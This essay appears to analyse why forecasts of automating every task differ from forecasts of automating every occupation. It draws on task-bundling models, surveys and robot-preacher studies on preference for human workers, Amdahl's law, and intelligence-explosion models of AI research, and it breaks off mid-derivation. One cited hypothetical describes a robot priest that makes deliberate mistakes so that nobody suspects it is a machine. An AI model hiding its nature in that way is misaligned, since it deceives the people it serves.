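Suppose a worker has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the quality of the output is the five task qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each task, the output has a quality of 2⁵ = 32. A machine that does every task at a quality of 3 beats her on each one and reaches 3⁵ = 243 alone. But if the machine does four tasks and she spends all ten hours on the fifth, the quality is 3⁴ × 10 = 810. An employer who dismissed her because the machine was better at every task would lose 70% of that quality.

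The example exaggerates the benefit of spending more time on one task, since the tenth hour rarely adds as much as the first. If no amount of attention could get her above 3, she would add nothing. But the example shows that "better than human workers" is ambiguous. The machine is better than a worker who does all five tasks herself but worse than one who leaves four of them to machines. The survey's definitions require the machines to be unaided but don't specify whether the people may use machines. Someone estimating the date for "every task" may compare the machine with a person who does the task as part of a busy day, as people do now. Someone estimating the date for "all occupations" may think of the surgeons and scientists of that time, who will have excellent machines. The second comparison is harder for the machine to win, so a respondent could give a later date for occupations without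 making a logical error.

The same model suggests reasons to distrust forecasts that add up tasks. Automating one task changes how much an employer gains by automating the next, so firms may automate several at once after a long period of automating none. Workers can also earn more while machines take over parts of their jobs, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures, which average the risk over a job's tasks, overstate how many workers will be displaced. These results apply to jobs in which people still do some of the tasks. Once machines do every task better than even a fully focused person, employers in the model have no reason to keep a worker.

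### Responsibilities that no list records

Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes some machines that have appeared in gardens, including automatic irrigation, pest detectors, laser scarecrows and a weeding robot. Together, they do a good part of a gardener's work. But none of them would detect that the neighbour's new extension has put the roses in the shade, because nobody has made that a task. People who are good at their jobs spend much of their time working out what needs doing, which has to happen before anyone can list the tasks.

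They also set priorities. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* gives the example of a factory's head of engineering, who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and has to get both the workers and the management to agree. The best choice for each decision depends on the others. Even if an AI system could choose equipment very well when given a budget and a floor plan, someone would still have to decide on those.

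*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as a bundle of two tasks, where AI can either help the worker with one of them or take it over and leave her the other. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the bundle is weak and the job shrinks, but if they are expensive to separate, the bundle is strong and the worker keeps the whole job, with AI as a tool. *The task is not the job*, from economist Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent, lists three things that make bundles strong. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so that nobody can sort the easy cases from the hard ones in advance. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And when several contributors produce one result, it may be impossible to tell whose mistake ruined it.

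A customer service company in Hangzhou had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents for delicate conversations. A manager there said that separating these from routine ones would mean constantly switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high." Garicano calls the ability AI needs to work alone the "autonomy threshold" and says it is higher for messier work, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). AI may therefore be unable to do a whole job alone even if it can do each task alone when someone hands it over neatly.

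The bundling of tasks into jobs is a good explanation of why AI that can do most of a job often doesn't replace the worker, but it is less relevant to machines that can do the whole job. If talking to the patient helps a radiologist read the scan, it should also help a machine that does both. In the two-task model, the human always does at least one task, so the model doesn't cover the situation in the survey question.

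### The reply that machines can coordinate too

A machine that can do every task can presumably also notice what needs doing and set priorities. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, make this argument about AI agents, which get a goal instead of a task, choose their own tools and deliver a finished product. In their example, an agent told to research a legal question decides for itself which clause to research first and when to bother the partner. An analyst who found that AI could do 80% of a paralegal's tasks might still consider her job safe because someone has to make these decisions, but they no longer protect her job if the agent makes them too.

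Gupta and Kumar argue convincingly that machines that had mastered every other task on the list would be able to coordinate them too, whatever one thinks of today's agents. However, the reply changes what "task" means. The recognisable result of coordinating a piece of legal research is the completed research, so a machine that coordinates it well has done the whole thing. Similarly, running a parish can't just be a 22nd item on O\*NET's list of tasks for the clergy, because it includes the other 21. Anyone who counts coordination as a task has therefore accepted that tasks can be as large as occupations, in which case machines can't automate all tasks before they automate all occupations.

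A respondent who takes "tasks" to mean small tasks can, without contradiction, expect machines to do all of them long before they can do all jobs. But it is hard to see why the gap should be 56 years. Machines would have to outdo people at every short piece of work, including short pieces of planning, checking and programming, for all that time without anyone managing to combine these abilities into a machine that does a job. That could happen if long projects require something quite different from short ones, such as learning over years from a particular workplace. This would be surprising, and the survey didn't ask respondents to explain the gap.

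Accountability for the result is a harder case because it isn't an ability. On a building site, an electrician and a plumber may both need the same wall on the same day, and no contract specifies who goes first. Silicon Continent uses this example to explain what economists call residual decision rights, the authority to decide whatever nobody has settled in advance. Exercising these rights is "not a cognitive task, but an institutional one," since others accept the decision partly because the person who made it can be sued, fired or publicly blamed. Garicano writes that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but that the courts, registries and licences that give it to human managers took centuries to build.

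How much this matters for the survey depends on its instructions. Companies can be sued even though they aren't human, which suggests that being human isn't what counts, so the human-advantage exclusion may not apply. But if a machine makes the right decision about the wall and lacks only the legal standing to impose it, the obstacle is to adoption rather than feasibility.

### Occupations that change as they lose tasks

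The first premise, that an occupation is a set of tasks, also has to specify a date, because jobs lose tasks and gain others. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), MIT economist David Autor compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and found that 64.5% of the tasks that had disappeared were routine, while 75.6% of the new ones were abstract, involving reasoning, creativity or dealing with people. Proofreaders, for example, once had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, and later had to consult reference books on grammar and composition. A machine that could do every task in the 1977 description, but no others, could not have done the job in 2018.

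Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on workers depends on which tasks are automated. When machines take over the simpler tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. When machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so wages fall and employment grows. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. This left accounting clerks with problems and decisions that require training, and inventory clerks with counting and weighing. Krass reports that, as the theory predicts, wages rose and employment fell among accounting clerks, while wages fell and employment grew among inventory clerks.

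Travel agents seem to fit as well. Their US employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, but weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, according to Silicon Continent. Online booking removed the simple part of the job, and the agents who remain now plan expensive holidays.

These changes can't keep an occupation from being automated once machines can do *every* task, because the machines could do the new tasks too. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) extends the same framework to a future in which human labor is obsolete. But the changes make it easy to predict automation too early. A forecaster who estimates when machines will be able to do all of an occupation's current tasks is dating the automation of a version of the job that may no longer exist by then.

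### Counting jobs, tasks or actions

Estimates of how much work machines can take over vary widely depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave each of 702 US occupations a single score and concluded that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn then looked at tasks, and according to Gupta and Kumar, the share at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries. The two studies cover different countries, but much of the drop comes from the change in method. A single score for bookkeepers puts all of them at risk or none, while looking at tasks shows that some bookkeepers spend half the day on the phone with clients, and that most jobs include something that is hard to automate.

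Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. Silicon Continent points out that about a decade later, the United States has 1.6 million of them, and the government expects 5% more by 2034. Anyone who read the 94% as a prediction of unemployment was wrong, but employment figures don't measure what machines could do if firms let them. A single score is also hard to dispute. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) divided the scores among each job's tasks, so that people who do the job could see which tasks the method rated as automatable and object if they disagreed.

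Counting tasks doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to decide how many automatable tasks make a job automatable. According to Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a much-cited 2023 study found that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of American workers, but at least half the tasks of only about 19%. The survey's milestones require all of a job's tasks, and such counts tend to find very few jobs that meet that threshold. Schaal (2025) notes in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that an earlier study of machine learning found few occupations were fully automatable.

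Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, use units smaller than tasks, arguing that a task such as maintaining network security consists of several different actions. They break 923 occupations down into 2,087 activities and have four language models rate each activity for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could do. On the resulting index, data scientists are among the most automatable, at about 0.70, and caring and manual jobs are among the least. However, the title's claim that risk is the limit depends heavily on the formula, which gives at most 0.3 to any activity whose failure could lead to serious litigation and zero to any that could injure someone, no matter how well a machine does it. The index is therefore closer to a forecast of adoption than of feasibility.

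Gupta and Kumar take the opposite approach and try to measure whether an agent can handle a whole workflow. Their score puts 93.2% of 236 occupations above the threshold for moderate risk by 2030 in the most advanced region, the San Francisco Bay Area. They calculate it from assumed adoption rates and from keywords in O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, the word "negotiate" lowers a task's score, but "consult with clients" to resolve problems doesn't. Judges are among the highest-scoring occupations, which suggests that the method gives very little weight to accountability for decisions. Judges still score below 0.5, though, and the threshold for high risk is 0.65.

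The measures disagree, which isn't surprising given how many choices go into them. Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two well-known measures, one that compares job descriptions with patents and one that uses AI benchmarks. None of the measures gives a date by which the last task or occupation will be automated.

In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed AI researchers at conferences, who gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, according to Schaal. They expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Their date for 99% is 2068, which is later than the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for *every* task in 2016 (2061) or in 2022 (2060). People apparently expect the last few per cent of tasks to be harder to automate when they are asked about percentages than when they are asked about "every" task.

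## Priests, juries and other work that people want done by people

Some occupations might not be automated even if machines had every skill they require, because people want a person to do the work. Priests are the usual example. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for occupations in which employers hire humans just because they are human, although machines would be cheaper and better. AI researchers gave different dates for the automation of every task and every occupation. Nostalgic jobs would account for some of the gap if the researchers asked about occupations were thinking of priests, while those asked about tasks were thinking of laundry.

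### The parts of a priest's work

Machines can already write sermons, but the Catholic Church regards a homily as more than a text. Infostart's *Megvan Leó pápa véleménye a TikTokról és az AI-ról* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Pope Leo XIV told the priests of Rome, behind closed doors, not to write their homilies with AI. B1 TV's *Papa Leon le cere preoților să nu mai folosească AI pentru predici* reports his reason: a true homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI will never be able to do. A congregation can judge a homily's clarity, learning and soundness of doctrine without knowing who wrote it, but on this view an AI homily would be worse than a priest's even if the words were identical.

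The Pope also warned that a brain, like a muscle, wastes away without exercise. That worry is about the effect on priests, so it would apply even if nobody in the congregation noticed a difference. Cameli (2026), in *Priests*, an article in the Catholic magazine *America*, makes the same request and extends it to parents, teachers and catechists. Most of these people aren't ordained, so the objection can't be that only a priest may speak about the faith. The Vatican accepts some uses of AI in church, and at about the time of the Pope's warning it introduced a system that translates Masses in St Peter's Basilica live into 60 languages.

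Running a parish is mostly ordinary management. Someone has to draw up the budget, get the roof repaired and find a Sunday school teacher, and a machine that could do this for a charity could do it for a church. But some requests and decisions carry weight because of who makes them. A volunteer who gives up her Saturdays because the priest asked her might not do it for a program. If the parish has to close one of its two chapels, people will want to argue with the person who decided it.

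In counselling, the advice is harder to separate from the person who gives it. A machine can respond patiently at three in the morning, remember every earlier conversation and recognise when someone needs a doctor. That may be enough for a man who wants to stop drinking. But a widow may want to talk to someone who has also lost somebody and who will notice if she isn't at church on Sunday, and better advice from a machine wouldn't replace that.

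Rites take the least skill, at least outwardly. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot called BlessU-2 that was reading out blessings in five languages in Wittenberg in 2017. But some rites require more than the right words and gestures. In the Catholic Church, only a priest can celebrate Mass or absolve sins, and only a baptised man can become a priest, so no improvement in robotics would let a machine do either. Baptism is less strict. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even a non-Christian, provided they intend to do what the Church does, so a machine would qualify only if it could form an intention. Jewish public prayer requires ten adults but no rabbi, so the congregation has to be human.

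The hardest part of the job to learn can therefore be easier to automate than a simpler part. A machine can write a learned sermon, which a priest needs years of study to do, but it cannot replace him in speaking the words of absolution, which takes a few seconds.

### Four reasons to want a person

People who insist on a human priest, judge or nurse may have any of four reasons, and each would give way to something different.

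| Reason | Example | What would let a machine do it |
|---|---|---|
| The act is valid only if a qualified human performs it | Absolving sins | New doctrine |
| The law requires a person | Serving on a jury | New legislation |
| Someone must answer for the result | Approving a parish's accounts | Someone else accepting the blame |
| People value human company or effort | Visiting the dying, running a marathon | New tastes, or a large enough difference in price |

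Most jobs of this kind involve more than one of these reasons. The law requires judges to be human, but a defendant may also want a judge who knows what losing ten years would mean, and would still want one if the law allowed machine judges. Athletes, by contrast, are protected almost entirely by the value people place on human effort. Motorcycles are faster than any marathon runner, but they haven't reduced interest in marathons.

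The need for a person to take responsibility for work protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because that person doesn't have to do the work. A bishop could answer for accounts prepared by a machine, as he now does for those of a human bookkeeper, and he could do so for fifty parishes at once. A scientist could likewise sign off on many experiments run by machines, so in either case there may be only one job where there used to be fifty.

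Company and effort are different because they take up the person's time. A priest can't sit with two dying people in two hospitals at once, and a machine that took his place with one of them wouldn't give that patient his company. Demand for company and effort can therefore keep many people at work.

### Whether the human advantage explains the gap

The human-advantage exclusion applies to both survey questions. A respondent who followed it would ignore whether a rite needs a human priest to be valid and whether people take comfort in human company, and would count the priesthood as automatable once machines could do the rest of the job. The priesthood would then not delay either milestone.

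Respondents who ignored the exclusion in both questions wouldn't produce the gap either. Administering rites is a task, so anyone who thinks a machine can never do it should answer "never" for all tasks as well as for all occupations. The human advantage can explain the gap only if respondents apply the exclusion less when thinking of occupations than of tasks.

Respondents may find it harder to ignore the advantages of being human when they think about occupations than when they think about tasks. If they think of tasks as short pieces of work, such as folding laundry, there is no human advantage to ignore. But someone who looks for the last occupation to be automated and thinks of a judge or a nurse pictures a person, and it takes some effort to ignore the fact that she is human. Nobody has tested this hypothesis.

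The published results suggest that a preference for human workers can explain only part of the gap. Respondents predicted a later date for automating the work of AI researchers than for automating all tasks, and hardly anyone wants humans to do AI research for the sake of their company. The preference might also have led some respondents to name a nurse or an artist as the last to be automated, but it is an unlikely reason to name a mathematician or a programmer, as many did.

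A rough calculation also counts against this explanation. In 2023 the combined forecast for all tasks reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, which fits the simple curve described earlier. Suppose that the people asked about occupations had the same expectations, except for some who thought of priests and answered "never". About 46% of them would have had to answer "never" to move the 50% date to the survey's 93 years. Even then, the forecast would have reached 10% after about 7 years, compared with 14 in the survey. If a more believable 20% had answered "never", the 50% date would have moved from 24 years to 34, which explains only 10 of the 69 years between the two forecasts.

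AI Impacts could test the hypothesis by spelling out the exclusion for half of the respondents to each question, telling them to assume that churches, courts and customers all accept machines. If the hypothesis is right, these respondents should give a much earlier date for occupations than the other half does, and almost the same date for tasks.

### Which occupations the public would hand over

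Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults, rather than AI researchers, to measure how widespread the preference for humans is (*Performance or Principle*, 2025 working paper). Participants rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940, first for current AI and then for AI that does the job better than people and at a lower cost (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). The second scenario is close to AI Impacts' definition of a fully automatable occupation, but without the instruction to disregard the advantages of being human. It therefore shows roughly which jobs people would still want humans to do after the all-occupations milestone.

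In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), participants supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Many of their objections were therefore about quality or cost. They remained unconvinced about the other 42%, which include nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers. They considered automating about 12% of all occupations (some 113) morally repugnant, however well the AI performed.

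Friis and Riley's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) scores this repugnance from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), with marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52) also near the top. File clerks scored 2.17. The high-scoring jobs have little in common except that at least one of the four reasons for repugnance applies to each. Their order means very little, because 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations come to about 25 per occupation. If individual scores typically differ from the average by two points, the average of 25 scores has a standard error of 0.4, much more than the difference between clergy and childcare workers but far less than the difference between clergy and file clerks.

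The sample matched the US adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which makes it the right sample for finding out what voters might allow. It is less suitable for predicting the demand for priests, because it includes people who never go to church, and their objections to robot priests don't add to the demand for human ones. People may also buy things they would vote against, so participants who objected to automated bakeries in the survey could still buy bread from them if it were cheaper.

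### Robots in the pulpit

Jackson and colleagues observed how people behave after a machine preaches to them. Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, where a humanoid robot named Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon with sound and light effects, and human priests preach in an adjacent building. The researchers paid visitors leaving either building 1,000 yen (about 8 dollars) to fill in a questionnaire, then gave them the chance to donate some or all of it to the temple. Of the 398 visitors in the analysis, 80% of those who had heard a human donated something, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot. There was no clear difference in how many donated the whole sum.

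Visitors chose which building to enter, so the two groups differed from the start. Only 39% of the robot's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preachers' listeners. The difference in donations remained when Jackson and colleagues adjusted for belief and earlier donations, but they couldn't adjust for the sermons, which also differed.

Their second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided both problems. A robot and a human gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days, in random order. The robot's listeners gave about a quarter less of the 5 Singapore dollars they had received, and fewer of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple. They also rated the temple 0.8 points less credible on a five-point scale. The evidence is somewhat weaker than one would expect from a study of 239 people, because the researchers randomised days and had only two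 weeks. They were comparing two small groups of days, and a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

For the third study, they asked 274 American Christians to read a sermon online. Everyone read the same text, but half believed a preacher had written it and half believed an AI program had. Those who thought the author was an AI expected to feel less committed to their faith after hearing such a sermon in church (5.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.4 for the others). They also rated the author as much less credible, mainly because they thought it had less of a mind. Jackson and colleagues relate this to a theory of why religions demand sacrifices. A celibate priest makes his faith believable by giving something up, while a robot has nothing to give up and, as far as its listeners can tell, no beliefs.

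The Singapore and online studies are direct evidence that people value the same sermon differently depending on who they think is behind it. They don't show that people refuse the machine's version. Two thirds of Mindar's listeners gave money to the temple, and a drop of one point in ten is small. Jackson still doubts that machines will ever fully replace religious leaders, who "need credibility, and robots aren't credible" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2023). But his own figures from Kyoto show only a modest gap, with visitors rating the robot's credibility 3.1 out of 5 and the human preachers' 3.5.

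All three studies are about sermons, the part of a priest's job where validity matters least. A Catholic who tolerates a robot's sermon may still refuse to confess to it. Nobody has studied what happens to a congregation that has had only a machine as its priest for ten years.

### What happens to these jobs when everything else gets cheap

If the preference for humans lasts, some occupations will survive even when machines can do everything. How many people they employ, and at what wage, depends partly on how customers spend the money they save on other things. Suppose that people spend a tenth of their income on human services and the rest on goods that machines make, and that human services then become *r* times as expensive relative to the machine-made goods. In a standard model of demand, the ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine-made goods changes by a factor of

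*r*^(1 − *σ*).

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one kind of purchase with the other when relative prices change. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services.

| Elasticity *σ* | At the start | Other goods 10 times cheaper | Other goods 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
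| 2 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

With an elasticity below 1, spending shifts towards human services. People with plenty of cheap furniture don't want ever more of it, so they spend what they save on things it can't replace. In the model's most favourable case, more than half of all spending eventually goes to work that people do for each other. If the elasticity is above 1, human services almost disappear.

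Which row applies depends on what competes with the human service. A cheap television is a poor substitute for a human therapist, which suggests a low elasticity, but a cheap machine therapist may be a good substitute. The optimistic row is therefore plausible for services such as sport or company for the dying, where customers pay mostly for a human presence, but much less plausible for services where people mainly want a problem solved.

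Even steady demand for human workers doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Korinek and Juelfs distinguish two ways labour could become economically redundant. In the strong form, machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. Nostalgic jobs prevent this, because a machine can't supply what the customer wants. In the weak form, some jobs still require humans, but so few that competition among workers pushes the wage below what they need to live on. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of an economy that needs only one worker, to switch on the machines every morning, and where everyone competes for that job.

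Nostalgic jobs could end up the same way. Suppose that 100 people each need 10,000 dollars a year to live, and all of them find work in human services. If customers spend 2 million dollars a year on these services, the workers earn 20,000 dollars each. If customers spend only 500,000, the workers earn 5,000 each, so they all have jobs but can't live on the pay. They would do better if cheap machine-made goods also lowered the cost of living, so the outcome depends on whether wages fall faster than that cost.

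People who prefer a human priest to a robot also need an income to pay him, and a parish whose members have all lost their jobs may not have one. Korinek and Juelfs point out that the income could come from capital or government benefits instead of wages. But if a few people own most of the machines, demand for human services will reflect what those few want, which may be, for example, more tennis coaches than priests.

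### Whether the preference would last

Nostalgic jobs also require that customers can tell humans from machines. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than a human priest does and makes a few deliberate mistakes so that nobody suspects it. Such a robot would struggle to pass as human in a village where everybody knows the priest's family, but it could do so much more easily in online counselling. Sermons don't even require a robot, because a human priest can read out what a language model wrote. The Pope has called this a temptation, which suggests that congregations can't always tell.

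Korinek and Juelfs also doubt that people should go on preferring humans when machines have a better record. A well-designed artificial judge might be more accurate, more humane and less biased than human judges, and insisting on a human would then lead to more unjust sentences. This argument is strong in the case of judges, because the person harmed by a wrong decision is often not the person who preferred a human. It is weaker for priests, because there is no agreed measure by which a machine could do better. A believer who thinks that only a priest can absolve her isn't accepting a worse service for the sake of tradition, since in her view a machine can't absolve her at all.

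Falling prices are likely to weaken the preference for company more than the other three reasons. Korinek and Juelfs consider what happens if the cost of machines that replace people halves about every two years. At that rate, a machine counsellor that costs 100 dollars an hour today, as much as a human one, would cost about 3 dollars in ten years. Friis and Riley's participants imagined AI that was cheaper than a person, and someone who pictures a saving of 10% may answer differently from someone who pictures 97%. In many places, there is also no person available to do the work. A parish that hasn't had a priest for years might accept a machine that leads prayers and visits the sick, while still preferring a priest.

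The effect of familiarity is harder to predict. People found robot preachers less credible largely because they believed robots have no mind, and that belief could change as machines get better at conversation. But even the participants most inclined to see robots as human-like found them less credible than human preachers. Jackson and colleagues also suspect that novelty made their robots more appealing, in which case familiarity would make robots less popular. Riley expects that people may become less comfortable with automation once it happens, because they will have more at stake than in a thought experiment. His survey didn't ask participants about automating their own occupations.

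There is some evidence on whether people act on what they say about AI, though none of it concerns priests. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compared workers' wishes with use of the chatbot Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of that use. Wishes may be a poor guide to behaviour, but perhaps the chatbot was not much help in those jobs, or few people work in them. Moral objections seem to be a better guide. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study by de Mello and colleagues in which people whose moral opposition to AI was one standard deviation stronger used it 42% less, even where it would have benefited them. The researchers had recorded these objections up to 573 days before the behaviour, so people weren't just making up principles to justify what they already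 did. Stated objections are most likely to hold for clergy and childcare workers, because these occupations have the highest repugnance scores.

Competition can override the wishes of employers and workers more easily than those of customers. A law firm that keeps its human researchers out of loyalty will lose clients to a cheaper rival if the clients care only about the result. If customers want a human, competition favors organizations that provide one. The Singapore temple that let a robot preach lost both credibility and donations. But customers' preferences protect these jobs only if customers know who did the work. A congregation can't object to a machine-written sermon if the priest doesn't mention where it came from.

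## Why research speed depends on research tasks

A congregation may insist on a human priest, but a hospital will use a new antibiotic whether a chemist or a machine discovered it, because the drug kills the same bacteria either way. A better training algorithm likewise saves the same computing power whoever thought of it. Machines could therefore do all research even if people still worked as priests, judges and tennis coaches. In that world, labor would never be fully automated in practice, but research could run at many times its present speed.

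Research also needs fewer kinds of work than the whole economy does. The staff of an AI laboratory propose experiments, write code, run it and interpret the results. Machines could therefore learn to do research before they reach the all-tasks milestone, which includes unrelated work such as cutting hair.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bold version of this argument. In this version, regulation and public opinion may slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would be "enough to kick off intense feedback loops", and the automated researchers would then remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. Whether that is right depends first on how much faster research gets when machines do some of its tasks and people do the rest.

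### The last few per cent

Suppose a project takes a scientist 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 10.9 days, which makes it about 9 times faster. If AI does a share *f* of the work at *s* times human speed,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

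| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If 90 days of a 100-day project are automated, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than 10 times faster. Raising the AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed adds less than one to the speed-up. Automating another nine days, with the AI still at 100 times human speed, raises the speed-up from about 9 to 50. Automating the last day then doubles it, because that day, though only 1% of the original project, takes up half of the time that remains.

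The share *f* measures working time, so it can't be calculated by counting tasks. A laboratory that has automated 19 of its 20 tasks may have automated only 50% of its working time, if the twentieth task takes up the other half. Even once AI can do the last tasks, it may do them more slowly than the others. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, harder tasks need exponentially more computing power each time an AI does them. If AI did 99% of the project at 100 times human speed but the last 1% at only twice human speed, the overall speed-up would be 67 instead of 100.

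### Moving people to the remaining tasks

The formula applies to one scientist who does everything herself and turns to the remaining tasks as soon as the AI has finished. In a laboratory with specialists, the gain depends on whether they can change jobs. Suppose 90 people write code and analyse data, 10 design experiments, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. AI then does a hundred times as much coding and analysis as the 90 did. If the 90 can't learn to design experiments, the laboratory completes no more experiments per year than before, because the 10 designers were already busy. If all 90 learn to design experiments, the laboratory completes ten times as many.

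Between these extremes, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution *σ*, which here measures how well extra analysis makes up for a shortage of experiments. In *GATE*, tasks combine according to a standard formula that applies to a laboratory as well as to an economy:

output = (*f* × *a*^*ρ* + (1 − *f*) × *h*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *a* is the factor by which automated work increases, and *h* is the factor by which the remaining human work increases. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *a*^*f* × *h*^(1 − *f*). The table shows how much the laboratory's output rises.

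| Elasticity *σ* | Programmers can't move | All programmers move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1 | 63 | 79 |

The default setting in *GATE* lets people move freely between tasks, and an alternative doesn't let them move at all. *GATE* describes the first assumption as rather aggressive and the second as extremely conservative. In an AI company, someone who no longer has to write code can probably start proposing experiments within weeks. Biologists whose remaining bottleneck is surgery on mice would need longer to retrain. The model only allows values of *σ* below 1, so the tasks left to people always hold back the rest. But that is an assumption made to study bottlenecks, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which AI research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the others.

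### Computing power and experiments

A laboratory that has automated all its labour still has to test its ideas, and tests in AI research need computing power. Suppose research output is the product of the square roots of labour and compute. If compute stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold, and a hundredfold increase in output would take ten thousand times the labour.

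Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company, which employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its computers. In this example, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by 32. But these AI researchers would run on the same kind of chips as experiments. If the company moved half the chips from experiments to its new researchers, output would be multiplied by only 22.

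The exponents of 0.5 are there to simplify the arithmetic, and the true relationship could be much less favourable. They imply an elasticity of 1, but if it were 0.5, with labour and compute equally important, no amount of extra labour could more than double the output of a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the one attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI companies and calls its findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest into experiments. Experiments are clearly a large input, although a company with many chips and few researchers might run some it doesn't need.

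It is also unclear how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. A technique that improves a small model may not help one a thousand times larger, in which case researchers would have to test it at full size. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so.

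Some algorithms are useful only with large amounts of compute. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. There is evidence that past progress in algorithms has helped large models much more than small ones. But companies were building ever larger models and had good reason to look for algorithms that suited them, so researchers with few chips might find algorithms that need less compute.

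In reality, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This growth is already part of today's pace, so faster software research alone speeds up overall progress by less. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), splits the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors: about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms, which multiply to about 11. If AI tripled the speed of research on algorithms alone, their yearly factor would become 3³ = 27 and the product about 101. The overall pace would then be a little less than twice today's.

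### From faster research to better AI and back

Better batteries don't help to invent the next battery, but better AI can help to develop the next AI. The simplest version of this feedback, in which AI already does all the research, has four steps:

1. Researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power.
2. On the same chips, the company can now run twice as many AI researchers.
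3. They make discoveries faster, though not twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
4. The easiest discoveries are now behind them, and the next ones take more effort.

Progress accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models express this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for technology in general:

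*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

*A* is the efficiency of the AI, *Ȧ* is how fast it improves, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* its productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, while *β* is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour is proportional to efficiency. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

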